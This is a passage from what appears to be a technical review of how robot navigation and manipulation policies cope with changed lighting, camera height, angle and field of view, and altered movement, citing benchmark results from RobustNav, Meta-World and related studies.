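Shifting the hue of an image has a different effect from changing the colour of the light. A surface's colour in the image is roughly its own colour multiplied by the colour of the light. Under a reddish lamp of (1, 0.5, 0.5), the brown table changes from (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.1), and a white wall turns pink. A hue shift that turns the table turquoise leaves the wall white, because white and grey have no hue. Success on hue-shifted images is therefore weak evidence that a policy can cope with coloured lamps.

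A darkened picture also lacks some effects of a real dark room. In the dark, a camera uses a longer exposure or stronger amplification, which adds blur or noise. Chattopadhyay and colleagues test blur and noise separately, at settings that do not depend on the light level.

### How navigation agents cope with dark and damaged images

In tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, low light at the worst severity harms the ObjectNav agent much more than the PointNav agent. When the agents have a colour camera and no depth sensor, the success rate falls from 98.82% to 94.36% in PointNav and from 31.05% to 10.78% in ObjectNav, a drop of about two thirds in ObjectNav successes.

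The most likely reason is the simulated GPS and compass in PointNav. They give the goal's direction and distance at every step and indicate when the agent is close enough to stop. The agent needs its camera only to get around walls and furniture, and a dark image still shows their outlines. The ObjectNav agent must recognise its target, such as a mug or a television, in the image, both to approach it and to stop at the right place.

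A test of object detection also supports this explanation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, on AI2-THOR images and tested it on the 12 kinds of object used in ObjectNav. Its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and outlining objects correctly, fell from 62.93 to 6.56 in the most severe low light. The navigation agents do not use this detector, but the result shows how hard it becomes to recognize objects in these images.

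In low light, the PointNav agent still reached 99.4% of the goals within 2.28 m, but only 85.3% of those more than about 4.4 m away, compared with 97.9% under normal light. Longer routes usually have more obstacles, so the agent depends more on its camera.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the position sensor, because the two tasks also differ in difficulty and amount of training. A PointNav agent trained without the sensor would be a more direct test.

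The effect of low light is easier to judge when compared with other kinds of image damage. Motion blur smears the image along a line, defocus blur softens it in all directions, and speckle noise adds random errors that are larger in bright areas. The table gives success rates at the middle and worst of the five severity levels. These rates are averaged over three evaluation runs, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

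| Image | PointNav, level 3 | PointNav, level 5 | ObjectNav, level 3 | ObjectNav, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 97.5% | 93.4% | 21.6% | 11.7% |
| Motion blur | 98.8% | 96.2% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Defocus blur | 94.6% | 75.8% | 15.6% | 4.2% |
| Speckle noise | 89.2% | 66.7% | 14.9% | 8.7% |
| Spatter | 38.4% | 34.6% | 7.1% | 7.8% |

Without corruption, the corresponding success rates were 99.0% in PointNav and 31.8% in ObjectNav. Moderate low light therefore barely affects the PointNav agent but reduces the ObjectNav agent's successes by about a third.

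With spatter added to the image, the PointNav agent fails in about two thirds of episodes, even though it has the same GPS and compass as before. It still reaches 74.9% of the nearest goals but only 10.2% of the farthest ones. Knowing the direction of the goal is often enough when little stands in the way, but on a longer route the agent must also see well enough to tell furniture from free floor. Drops on the lens hide parts of both and may look like obstacles themselves.

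Tests on corrupted still images are a poor guide to how well a navigation agent will handle the same corruptions. The detector scores about as badly with spatter (7.96) as in low light (6.56), yet PointNav success is 34.6% with spatter and 93.4% in low light. ResNet-18, which the agents use as their encoder, classifies 69.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 35.8% in low light, 19.7% with spatter, 9.4% with defocus blur and 7.8% with speckle noise. Spatter is the worst corruption for PointNav even though blur and noise reduce classification accuracy more. A plausible reason is that classification relies on fine detail, which blur removes, while steering relies on large shapes, which blur mostly preserves.

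Changes that do little harm alone can also be severe in combination. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a second corruption to a cracked lens, which by itself reduces PointNav success to 82.1%. Adding low light reduced success to 70.2%, compared with about 78% if the two corruptions had caused failures independently. Adding motion blur, which alone lowers success by only 3 points, reduced it to 26.0%, compared with about 80% under independence. A robot that passes a separate test for each fault may still fail when two faults occur together.

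Visual changes also impair a more sophisticated agent, Occupancy Anticipation, which won a 2020 PointNav competition in the Habitat simulator. It builds a map as it moves, and errors caused by the camera images can end up in that map. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested its colour-only version in digital copies of real buildings. Low light reduced its success from 88.9% to 63.3% and increased the average episode from 241 to 566 steps, while spatter reduced success to 47.5%. The buildings and the agent both differ from those in the main tests, so the size of the drop is not directly comparable.

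### Lighting and pretrained encoders in manipulation

Camera-based manipulation resembles ObjectNav more than PointNav. Joint sensors measure where the robot's hand is, but the policy has to find the button or drawer handle in the image. Several studies have tested whether a frozen encoder makes such a policy less sensitive to lighting.

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, compared 15 pretrained vision models on ten tasks in two simulated manipulation environments. They changed the lighting and surface textures and added irrelevant objects. Models pretrained specifically for manipulation, for example on first-person videos of people handling objects, were not reliably robust to even subtle changes. Among vision transformers, a common type of image network, how well the network's internal attention separated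 objects from their background was a better predictor of robustness. It may therefore be a mistake to choose a model because its training videos resemble the robot's task.

How a policy uses an encoder's output also matters. Such an encoder produces one vector for each small patch of the image and one summary vector for the whole image. Many policies use only the summary, which combines the task's objects with the lighting and the background. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) instead keeps the encoder frozen and trains a small module to weight the patches by their relevance to the task. The paper tests 14 encoders, including CLIP, in simulation with randomised lighting. The randomisation includes the light's direction, so shadows fall in new places.

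*The Temporal Trap* (2025) describes a test of the same module on a real robot that pushes a cube into an outline on a table. Both policies learned from 20 demonstrations and used DINO, an image network trained without labels. The experimenters then dimmed the ceiling lights or put a lamp near the goal, where the shiny table reflected it. The policy with the attention module completed the task in all the changed scenes, while the policy that used only the summary vector moved almost randomly.

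That is a striking difference for two policies with the same encoder, although only three of the eight test scenes changed the lighting. It also makes other experiments harder to interpret. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) compares encoders in three conditions: standard light, dimmed light, and an extra bulb that casts shadows across the workspace. All the policies train only in standard light, and the paper attributes any change in success to the visual representation. This is reasonable when comparing encoders that feed the same kind of policy, but the cube-pushing test shows that the size of each drop also depends on how the policy uses the encoder's output. Testing dimming and shadows separately is an advantage over RoboTHOR's low-light test, which only darkens the picture.

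Some recent methods try to remove lighting from the policy's input. *Mask World Model* (2026) presents a policy that predicts the outlines of objects instead of full colour images, since outlines change little when the light does. After training on 50 demonstrations for each of four real-robot tasks, the policy succeeded in 56.3% of trials in dimmer or brighter light, and in 42.5% when the objects were replaced with ones of the same shape in new colours. Across these two changes and new tablecloths, it kept an average of 62% of its normal success rate.

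*Lift, See, Act* (2026) pretrains the policy to learn the three-dimensional layout of a scene. It compares pretraining methods in Meta-World and tests low light on a real robot. The policy kept more of its success in low light than one pretrained with HRP, an earlier method. Each condition had 20 trials, so only large differences between the two are reliable.

The smallest drop in success was for a robot that relies more on shape than colour. In *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut the light on a real robot's table from about 300 lux, typical of an indoor workspace, to 27 lux. Without further training, success over five tasks fell from 98% (49 of 50 trials) to 92% (46 of 50). Results changed on only one task, pushing a cylinder past a line, where successes fell from ten in ten trials to seven.

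Three extra failures are weak evidence of any effect. If the light made no difference to the cylinder task, three failures in 20 trials would all fall under the same lighting about 21% of the time. The lux values are approximate because Shang and colleagues measured them with a phone app, though they kept the phone in the same position for both readings.

The result is also weak evidence about policies that use colour images. This robot's policy receives a point cloud, a set of positions in space measured by a depth camera. The camera projects its own infrared pattern onto the scene, so it depends much less on room lighting. The 6-point drop is best compared with the drops of other depth-based robots. A policy with an ordinary camera could lose far more when the light falls to an eleventh of its usual level.

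## Changes in camera height, position, angle and field of view

Unlike a colour change, a camera change moves objects within the image, makes them larger or smaller, and hides some surfaces while revealing others. The correct action usually stays the same, because the room and the task have not changed, but the policy has to infer it from an image with a different layout.

### How each change alters the image

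Suppose a point lies a distance Z in front of the camera and a distance X to one side of the line along which the camera points. In a simple camera model, it appears

x = f × X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image. The focal length f, measured here in pixels, sets the magnification. The same formula gives vertical positions. The examples below use f = 136, the value for the normal camera in RobustNav.

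From a level camera 1 m above the floor, a spot on the floor 2 m ahead appears 68 pixels below the centre of the image. If the camera is lowered to 0.5 m, the same spot appears only 34 pixels below the centre, where a spot 4 m away appeared from the original height. A policy that learned at the original height to judge distance by how low something is in the image would therefore overestimate its distance by a factor of two.

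When a level camera is raised or lowered, the horizon stays in the middle of the image but crosses different objects, because it always passes through things at the camera's height. Camera height also determines which surfaces are visible. A camera higher than a kitchen worktop captures the bowl standing on it, while a lower one may capture only cupboard doors.

Moving the camera sideways shifts near objects in the image more than far ones, an effect called parallax. If the camera moves 10 cm to the left, an object 1 m away shifts about 14 pixels to the right and one 4 m away shifts about 3. A chair may then hide a different part of the wall behind it.

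Turning the camera on the spot causes no parallax, so no object comes out from behind another. A 10° turn moves everything near the centre of the image by about 24 pixels, whatever its distance. Objects enter the image at one edge and leave at the other, and tilting the camera up or down also moves the horizon.

The field of view (FOV) determines f. For an image w pixels wide,

f = (w / 2) / tan(FOV / 2)

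Narrowing the view therefore enlarges everything by the same factor and cuts off whatever lies near the edges.

### Halving the field of view

RobustNav includes a test in which the camera's field of view shrinks from 79° to 39.5° while the image remains 224 pixels wide. The focal length rises accordingly:

- at 79°, f = 112 / tan(39.5°), or about 136 pixels
- at 39.5°, f = 112 / tan(19.75°), or about 312 pixels

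Objects therefore look 2.3 times larger. An object 2.3 m away looks as big as it previously did from 1 m, the distance at which an ObjectNav agent may stop. An agent that judges distance by apparent size could end the episode too early.

The new image covers only the middle 19% of the old one. If the camera is level and 1 m above the floor, the nearest visible floor is now 2.8 m away instead of 1.2 m, so low obstacles disappear from the image well before the agent reaches them. Successive images also overlap less. The views before and after a 30° turn now share 9.5° of the scene instead of 49°. The agent can still cover every direction by turning, but it has to remember more of what it has passed.

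Chattopadhyay and colleagues found large drops for agents with only a colour camera:

| Task | SR at 79° | SR at 39.5° | SPL at 79° | SPL at 39.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav | 98.82% | 42.49% | 83.13 | 31.73 |
| ObjectNav | 31.05% | 9.77% | 14.26 | 3.90 |

Difficulty in recognising objects can't be the main reason for the PointNav result. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues imitated the narrower view by cropping photographs, the image network ResNet-18 classified 45.4% of them correctly, compared with 35.8% in low light. Yet low light hardly affects the PointNav agent. The narrow view must instead harm navigation by leaving out the agent's surroundings or by distorting its sense of distance.

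In PointNav, the success rate of agents with a depth sensor fell only from 98.54% to 89.08%. A depth sensor measures distances directly, so enlarged objects should not mislead these agents. If the depth image narrowed along with the colour image, misjudged distances probably caused most of the colour-only agent's drop in success. If the depth image stayed wide, it also showed the surroundings missing from the colour image, and the comparison can't separate the effect of misjudged distances from that of missing surroundings.

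In ObjectNav, adding depth input made almost no difference under the narrow field of view. The success rate of the agent with depth fell from 35.62% to 9.86%, compared with 18% to 25% under every other visual corruption. An agent can't use depth readings to identify a television outside the image, and an episode counts as a success only if the target is in view at the end.

### Camera settings in the ConPE tests

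Choi and colleagues both narrow and widen the field of view in their AI2-THOR kitchen. Their normal setting is 63.5, presumably in degrees, and their listed examples run from 29.7 to 127. In 224-pixel images, the narrowest view makes objects look 2.3 times larger than normal, almost the same enlargement as in RobustNav. The widest view makes them look 3.2 times smaller than normal.

A wide view takes in more of the room, but objects appear smaller in it. A bowl 20 cm across and 3 m away is about 12 pixels wide in the normal image and less than 4 in the widest. The CLIP encoder that Choi and colleagues use divides the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so the bowl would take up only a tiny part of one patch.

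Unlike the colour changes, changing the field of view also alters the task. The hand-written expert needed about 9.6 actions per episode at the normal setting, 35.8 at a setting of 46, and 23.3 at a setting of 29.7. It needed fewer than 9 with the two wider views. A lower success rate with a narrow view could therefore be partly due to the longer task. Zhang and colleagues, who vary the same factors in their tests of CAPO, divide the field of view into three ranges to keep training stable.

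The angle of each look up or down stays at 30° in all the examples Choi and colleagues list. This angle is a property of the agent's actions, not of the camera's mounting.

In Meta-World, Choi and colleagues vary the camera's position instead. They give the positions as 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 without units, so the settings can't be converted into centimetres or degrees. The expert's demonstrations had the same length and reward at positions 1.0 and 2.0, so this change doesn't make the task harder for a policy that knows where the objects are.

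In a supplementary test that changed one factor at a time, EmbCLIP succeeded in 71.6% of episodes with changed camera positions and ConPE in 78.1%. These were EmbCLIP's second-lowest and ConPE's third-lowest scores among the ten factors. The test's description doesn't name the simulator, so these figures may not be from Meta-World.

### Camera height and transfer to other robots

Neither Choi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues vary camera height in training, even though it differs greatly between robots. It does change in a demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a CAPO policy on AI2-THOR's ManipulaTHOR agent, a mobile robot with an arm, then placed the same policy on two other robots without further training. These were Stretch RE1, which carries its camera on a tall mast, and the much lower LoCoBot.

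According to Zhang and colleagues, the policy navigated effectively on both robots. They illustrate this with images but give no success rates, so a reader can't tell whether success fell slightly or sharply. The robots also move differently, so even a measured drop would not isolate the effect of camera height. A better test would raise or lower the camera on a single robot in steps and keep everything else the same.

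### Moving the camera around Meta-World's table

The evidence for manipulation is much more detailed. Tao and Huang (2026), in *Reading Geometric Anchors*, tested eight Meta-World tasks with a camera that normally sits 1.5 m from a point on the table and looks down at 20°. They moved the camera around that point by up to 30° sideways (azimuth) or up to 30° upward (elevation). The camera always pointed at the same spot, and its distance and field of view did not change.

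These rotations also change the camera's position. A 5° change in azimuth moves the camera about 12 cm, and a 30° change moves it 73 cm. In Xie and colleagues' main comparison, camera positions vary by only 2.5 cm either side of the usual one.

The simplest policy in the study is Diffusion Policy, a common imitation method that starts with random numbers and refines them in steps into a short sequence of movements. It learned each task from 400 demonstrations, all recorded by the normal camera. Averaging Tao and Huang's results over the eight tasks, with 100 trials for each task and view, gives these success rates:

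| Camera moved by | Azimuth | Elevation |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| 5° | 52.1% | 44.5% |
| 10° | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| 15° | 28.3% | 26.4% |
| 20° | 23.6% | 21.4% |
| 30° | 19.1% | 18.1% |

The effect differed sharply between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the five tasks that require the robot to grasp an object and place it precisely, such as putting a nut on a peg, a 5° change in azimuth cut average success from 94% to 25%, and a 30° change cut it to almost zero. In the other three (pressing a coffee machine's button, opening a door and closing a window), success barely changed at 5° and was still about 51% at 30°.

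Changing only the camera's distance can be just as harmful. In ManiSkill3, another manipulation simulator, Tao and Huang moved the camera 20% further away, which reduced Diffusion Policy's average success on four tasks with cubes from 94% to 26%. The move made objects near the point the camera aims at look about a sixth smaller, a much milder change in size than in the RobustNav test.

### Why a policy fails when every object is still visible

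Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, found a similar drop in success in RLBench when they tested π0, a large model that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. After training from a single viewpoint, π0 succeeded in about 65.3% of episodes from that viewpoint and 6.3% after the camera was rotated by 15°, although the scene remained fully in view.

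They explain it as a mismatch of coordinates. An image shows where things are relative to the camera, but a standard policy outputs movements relative to the robot's base. To convert one into the other, the policy needs to account for the camera's orientation:

movement relative to the base = R × movement relative to the camera

The rotation R depends on the camera's orientation relative to the robot. If the camera never moves during training, R stays constant, so the network can learn a fixed mapping from image positions to arm movements and is not rewarded for estimating R.

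For example, suppose that "right" in the training images was exactly the robot's sideways direction. If the camera rotates by 15°, an object that appears 20 cm to the right of the hand is 19.3 cm to the side and 5.2 cm forwards or backwards. A policy that still treats right in the image as sideways moves the hand 20 cm sideways and misses by 5.2 cm. After a 5° rotation, it would miss by 1.7 cm, which is enough to spoil a grasp but may not matter when closing a window. This fits the difference between Tao and Huang's tasks.

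A policy could correct such an error by repeatedly comparing the hand with the object in the image. Its next movement would then cover most of the remaining 5.2 cm and leave a gap of only 1.4 cm. But the policies in both studies also receive the arm's position from its own sensors, so they can learn to use the image only for locating the object. If the moved camera makes such a policy misjudge the object's position by 5 cm, the hand goes to the wrong spot and the error doesn't shrink as it moves. This would explain why small rotations reduce performance so much, though it is an inference from the policies' inputs, not a measured cause.

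### Giving the policy other views, camera geometry or depth

If policies fail because the link between image and movement breaks, they should do better when they train on many viewpoints or receive enough information to calculate where things are. Tao and Huang compared eight ways of doing this. All eight trained on extra images, synthesised by the program GenWarp, that showed the demonstrations from other viewpoints. Each image used the action from the original demonstration as the correct one.

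| Method | What it uses besides the synthesised views | Original view | Azimuth changed | Elevation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, original view only | No synthesised views | 95.7% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| Diffusion Policy with synthesised views | Nothing else | 96.3% | 66.9% | 58.0% |
| Cam-DP | The direction of each pixel's line of sight | 96.6% | 71.7% | 72.7% |
| RAVEN | The same kind of camera geometry, built into the network's attention | 96.6% | 56.5% | 68.6% |
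| DP3 | 3D points from predicted depth | 90.0% | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | Image features placed in 3D using predicted depth | 96.6% | 73.4% | 71.9% |
| ReViWo | An encoder pretrained to separate viewpoint from content | 87.3% | 74.7% | 73.6% |
| CLASS | Similar features for images followed by similar actions | 95.7% | 73.7% | 76.2% |
| ReGeoAnch | Predicted depth, camera geometry and fixed reference points | 94.6% | 92.0% | 81.3% |

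Synthesised views alone raised average success with a moved camera from 30.3% to 62.5%. This supports the explanation, since the extra images break the fixed link between image position and movement.

Camera geometry helped less than one might expect. Cam-DP and RAVEN, which use it, averaged 72.2% and 62.6%, while ReViWo and CLASS reached 74.2% and 74.9% without camera geometry or depth. A policy trained on many viewpoints may be able to infer the camera's position from the table and robot in the image.

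*Learning View-Invariant World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Pang et al., 2025) introduced ReViWo. Its encoder learns to separate features that depend on the viewpoint from features that don't, partly by reconstructing one view of a scene from another. Tao and Huang combined this encoder with their own diffusion controller, so they tested the encoder rather than the complete method. The results also depended on the simulator. In ManiSkill3, ReViWo succeeded in only 43.9% of trials with a moved camera, while RAVEN succeeded in 91.9%, despite having the second-lowest average of these eight methods in Meta-World.

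Predicted depth also has limits. A single camera captures only the surfaces that face it, so when the camera moves, the set of measured points changes even if each point is in the right place. Shang and colleagues describe 3D representations as a source of viewpoint invariance, which would be true of a complete 3D model of the scene in the robot's coordinates. In the ManiSkill3 test with the camera 20% further away, DP3 succeeded in only 31.5% of trials, although its training had included synthesised views from that distance. Diffusion Policy, trained with the same synthesised views but without depth, succeeded in 86.5%.

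Tao and Huang designed ReGeoAnch to deal with the changing set of points. It works as follows:

1. A network predicts the depth of each pixel in the colour image. Together with the camera's known position and focal length, this gives each visible point a location in the robot's coordinates.
2. The method lays two grids of reference points, called anchors, over the scene. One has 972 anchors fixed relative to the robot's base, and the other has 4,096 that move with the gripper.
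3. Each anchor summarises the shape of the visible surfaces near it. If a new view reveals different points on the same cup, the nearby anchors still describe the same region.
4. An attention mechanism decides how much weight each anchor gets, based on the state of the arm and on the colours and shapes near the anchor. Only the shapes pass on to the part that generates the movement.
5. During training, an extra penalty applies when the original and synthesised views of one moment lead to different summaries.

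Colours can therefore affect which parts of the scene the policy uses, but not the geometric description of those parts. This selection was important, since success on six tasks with changed azimuth fell from about 87% to 59% when each anchor's weight depended only on how well the visible points covered it. Removing the penalty in step 5 lowered success by only about 4 percentage points. The camera's position and predicted depth are evidently not enough if the policy uses them poorly.

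Tao and Huang also directly compared the actions that each policy generated from the original view and from a new one, while keeping the arm and the objects still. The right action is the same in both cases, so any difference comes from the camera. On the four tasks on which they compared all the methods, ReGeoAnch's actions changed the least on average.

ReGeoAnch does not always perform best. When the camera was raised in the Pick Place task, RAVEN succeeded in 94.8% of trials and ReGeoAnch in 56.2%. Success rates can also differ sharply between neighbouring views. On the Assembly task, 3D Diffuser Actor succeeded in 92% of trials with the camera raised by 15°, 37% at 20° and 96% at 25°. Tao and Huang trained only one policy for each combination of task and type of camera change, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

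All the Meta-World test angles lie within the range of the synthesised training views. The table therefore measures how well the methods handle new angles between those seen in training, except for the Diffusion Policy trained only on the original view. In ManiSkill3, Tao and Huang also tested views 10° outside the training range. ReGeoAnch succeeded in 87.0% of trials when the camera was beyond the range sideways and 56.8% when it was above the range. The next best method, RAVEN, succeeded in 43.8% and 27.8%, and ReViWo in about 1% in both cases.

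ReGeoAnch also requires the new camera's exact position, both in training and in use. It tolerated small errors in it, but the largest errors tested were 2 mm in position, 0.2° in angle and 0.5% in focal length. Knocking the camera by 5° without recalibrating it would cause an angular error 25 times larger than the largest tested.

Li and colleagues try to avoid this requirement with CamVLA, an addition to existing models that estimates the camera's orientation from the image. One part of the network predicts the movement relative to the camera, another predicts R, and a fixed calculation combines them into a movement relative to the base. In RLBench they trained with cameras every 15° around the robot and tested at angles in between, never more than 5° from a training camera. CamVLA raised π0's success over six tasks from 33.2% to 51.4%. The 33.2% score suggests that π0 alone did not learn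 a general rule for converting image positions into movements, even with 13 training viewpoints per task.

They also tested a real robot arm on five household tasks, after training with five cameras. They rotated each of three test cameras around the robot's base and ran 300 trials per model at each angle. GR00T N1.7 is a large model of the same kind as π0.

| Rotation | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
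|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

CamVLA raised success rates at every camera angle, but its lead was already about 16 percentage points before the cameras moved. From 0° to 15°, π0's success rate fell 47 points without CamVLA and 50 with it, while GR00T N1.7's fell 50 points without it and 48 with it. CamVLA does better when measured by the share of the original success rate retained, which for π0 was 37% with CamVLA and 25% without.

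The gain at 0° fits Li and colleagues' explanation, because a standard model trained with five cameras has to link five different images to each movement. But performance fell steeply with CamVLA, so estimating the camera's orientation did not make these models robust to a 15° rotation.

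## Changes in step size and turning angle during navigation

When an agent's movement is changed, its images remain accurate, but a command moves it differently than in training. Colour and camera changes instead make a familiar place look unfamiliar. In the RoboTHOR apartments, the standard forward command moves the agent 25 cm and the standard turn is 30°. Researchers have changed both amounts, and have also made movements random, made them veer off course, or disabled them.

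### How each change affects the agent's path

Zeng, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Forward by Moving Backward*, describe an altered forward command as a sum:

distance moved = d + b + n

Here d is the commanded distance, b is an error that stays fixed during an episode, and n is a small random error redrawn at each step. The same sum applies to turns, with angles in place of distances.

A fixed new step size and a constant bias both change b, but for different lengths of time. Choi and colleagues use one step size for all episodes in a domain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues draw a new constant bias for every episode, so an agent would have to detect and correct it within that episode. Their random bias enlarges n instead of changing b.

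The constant bias is meant to imitate an unfamiliar floor, and the random bias a home with slippery and rough patches, because RoboTHOR could not vary friction within a scene. The random bias is only a loose imitation, since a real patch of carpet would shorten several steps in a row.

Sideways drift takes the agent 10° off its heading on every forward step. Each 25 cm step then has two parts:

- sideways: 0.25 × sin 10°, or about 0.043 m
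- forward: 0.25 × cos 10°, or about 0.246 m

The agent loses almost no forward distance, but the sideways error adds up. The table shows where an agent would end up if it issued 12 forward commands to cover 3 m and never corrected its course.

| Change | Effect of one command | Error after 12 forward commands |
|---|---|---|
| New step size of 1 cm | Every step covers 1 cm | 2.88 m short |
| Constant bias | Every step covers the same distance, between 10 and 40 cm | Up to 1.8 m short or long |
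| Random bias | Steps average 25 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm | Typically 35 cm short or long |
| Sideways drift | Every step goes 10° to one side | 52 cm to the side |
| Motor failure | One of the two turns does nothing | None until the agent needs that turn |

Constant errors in step size add up in proportion to the number of steps. Random errors partly cancel out, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. For example, random errors of 10 cm per step total about 35 cm over 12 steps (10 × √12). Turning errors can matter just as much. If a single turn is 15° too large, a 3 m walk in the new direction ends about 78 cm from the intended place.

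### Small steps and the limit on actions

An agent that takes shorter steps also needs more actions to cover the same distance, and RobustNav limits each episode to 300 actions. The table gives the number of forward steps, excluding turns, for a 3 m route and for the longest PointNav route.

| Step size | 3 m route | 9.61 m route |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 12 | 39 |
| 10 cm | 30 | 97 |
| 1 cm | 300 | 961 |

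With 1 cm steps, an agent would use all 300 of its actions to travel 3 m and have none left to turn or end the episode. A PointNav agent may stop 20 cm short of the goal, but the hard PointNav routes are all at least 4.4 m long, so even a perfect policy would fail on every one of them. To finish the longest route in time, an agent would need steps of just over 3 cm, even if it never had to turn.

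SPL ignores these extra actions, as the expert demonstrations in Choi and colleagues' kitchen showed. Smaller turns add actions too, though far fewer than smaller steps:

| Step and turn | Mean number of actions | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm, 30° | 9.58 | 0.90 |
| 25 cm, 5° | 24.9 | 0.91 |
| 1 cm, 30° | 110 | 0.97 |

SPL was probably higher at 1 cm because short steps let the expert follow the shortest path more closely and stop as soon as it succeeded. A study that varies step size should report both SPL and the number of actions, since SPL can rise while the number of actions grows.

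These averages also show that the kitchen routes are short. Cutting the step from 25 cm to 1 cm requires 25 times as many forward steps. If the routes otherwise stayed the same, the extra 100 actions imply about 4.2 forward steps per episode in the normal setting, or roughly 1 m of travel. By the same reasoning, the extra 15 actions with 5° turns imply about three ordinary turns.

Small steps also weaken the training signal. Choi and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward that arrives after 110 actions counts for about a third of its full value (0.99¹¹⁰). After 9.58 actions, it would count for 91%.

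### Results in the RoboTHOR apartments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their agents on each change in movement with clean images. These results are for agents with only a colour camera. The LoCoBot noise row uses a separate model of that robot's errors, including sideways slipping, from the software package PyRobot.

| Movement | PointNav SR | PointNav SPL | ObjectNav SR | ObjectNav SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
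| Normal | 98.82% | 83.13 | 31.05% | 14.26 |
| Constant bias | 92.81% | 77.83 | 31.51% | 14.09 |
| Random bias | 94.72% | 76.95 | 30.87% | 14.15 |
| Sideways drift | 95.72% | 76.19 | 29.68% | 13.58 |
| LoCoBot noise | 96.00% | 67.79 | 32.51% | 11.26 |
| Motor failure | 20.56% | 17.63 | 4.20% | 2.43 |

Apart from motor failure, no change lowered the PointNav agent's success rate by more than about 6 percentage points. ObjectNav success changed little. Averaged over three runs, it fell from 31.8% to 28.6% with drift, which may be a small real effect, but it was slightly higher than normal with random bias.

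With LoCoBot noise, the PointNav agent still reached 96% of its goals, but its successful episodes averaged an SPL of 0.71 instead of 0.84 because it took longer routes. The success rate doesn't reflect these longer routes, which would take a real robot more time and battery power.

Constant bias had the opposite effect. More episodes failed, but successful episodes still averaged 0.84, so their routes were as direct as before. The small target zone may be the cause. It extends only 20 cm from the goal, so an agent taking 40 cm steps can step over it unless the agent is walking straight at the goal. The ObjectNav zone extends 1 m from the object, which would explain why the same bias did no measurable harm there.

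### Why an agent can correct a wrong step but not a missing turn

These agents choose each action after receiving new sensor readings instead of following a route planned in advance, so the effects of an error inform the next decision.

Suppose the goal is 3 m straight ahead and each step covers 35 cm instead of 25 cm. An agent that took the 12 steps needed at the original step size would travel 4.2 m and overshoot by 1.2 m. A PointNav agent receives the remaining distance to the goal after every step, so it can stop after nine steps, 15 cm past the goal, without detecting that its steps have become longer.

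The agent can also correct for drift. As it slides to one side, its compass reading shows the goal moving away from straight ahead, and the agent turns. With 30° turns, it can keep its actual direction of travel within 15° of the goal, so each step still brings it about 24 cm closer until it is near the goal.

This correction depends on a position sensor that the experiment leaves intact. A robot that estimated its position by counting its commands would accumulate error in that estimate with every biased step. ObjectNav agents have no position sensor, but each new image shows where the television or door frame is relative to the camera, however long the last step was.

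This kind of correction fails when a turn is disabled. If the goal is to the left and the left turn does nothing, the goal is still to the left at the next reading, so the policy selects a left turn again. Better sensing does not help, because the agent already has accurate information about where the goal is. Adding a depth sensor did not change PointNav success under motor failure, which stayed at 20.56%. To face 30° to the left, the agent would have to turn right eleven times, which its training never rewarded because the left turn always worked.

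Zeng and colleagues measured this repetition in a similar test. An EmbCLIP agent whose left-turn action had no effect still tried to turn left an average of 94 times per PointNav episode.

An agent can fail to correct even a small error if the error leads to situations that its model handles badly. *NavWAM* (2026) presents a navigation model that predicts the images it will receive and chooses a short series of actions to match. In one real-world trial, the robot turned too far to the left, probably because of wheel friction. The model then predicted a future that did not fit the scene, and the robot followed the corresponding actions and drifted into a collision.

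That is a single illustrated failure, and other agents have done better. *FloorPlan-VLN* (2026) tests an agent that follows written instructions using a floor plan. Its success rate stayed relatively stable as noise and drift in its movements increased, and rose slightly at the lowest noise level.

Design can also affect how robust agents for the same task are. In *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents*, Rajic (2022) tested two successful entries from a 2021 PointNav competition with damaged images and noisy movement. Both did worse overall, but one, which had been designed for robustness, handled several of the changes easily.

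### Choosing actions by their effects

To cope with a missing turn, a policy cannot rely on what each command did in training. Zeng and colleagues built the Action Adaptive Policy (AAP) for this purpose. It estimates each action's effect during the episode and uses those estimates to choose actions.

An ordinary policy ends in a layer that has a separate set of weights for each action. The weights for "turn right 30°" are learned while that command turns the agent by roughly 30°, so they keep favouring it in the same situations even if it now turns the agent by 120°. AAP replaces this arrangement as follows:

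1. After each action, a frozen CLIP image network processes the image from before the action and the image from after it. Together with the goal, the two results describe what changed.
2. The number of the action selects a memory slot. A recurrent network combines the new change with whatever that slot already contains and produces a summary of the action's effect, made up of 128 numbers. The network uses the same weights for every action and does not receive the action's name.
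3. A second recurrent network keeps track of the agent's situation and goal.
4. A transformer, a network that compares all its inputs with one another, receives the situation and the full set of effect summaries. It gives each action a score. Its weights are also the same for every action, and it receives no information about their order, so it can tell actions apart only by their recorded effects.

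The memory in step 2 prevents hasty conclusions about what an action does. If the agent tries to move forward while facing a wall, nothing changes, but the summary still includes earlier successful steps. The action that ends the episode has a fixed summary instead, since no mechanical fault would change its meaning.

Zeng and colleagues train AAP with PPO and a second objective, predicting from each summary how the agent's position and heading will change. This encourages the network to include the real effect of an action in its summaries.

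The drawback of this design is that the agent starts every episode knowing nothing about its movement commands. Every command has the same summary at first, and therefore the same score, so the agent has to begin by trying commands more or less at random.

### How Zeng and colleagues tested AAP

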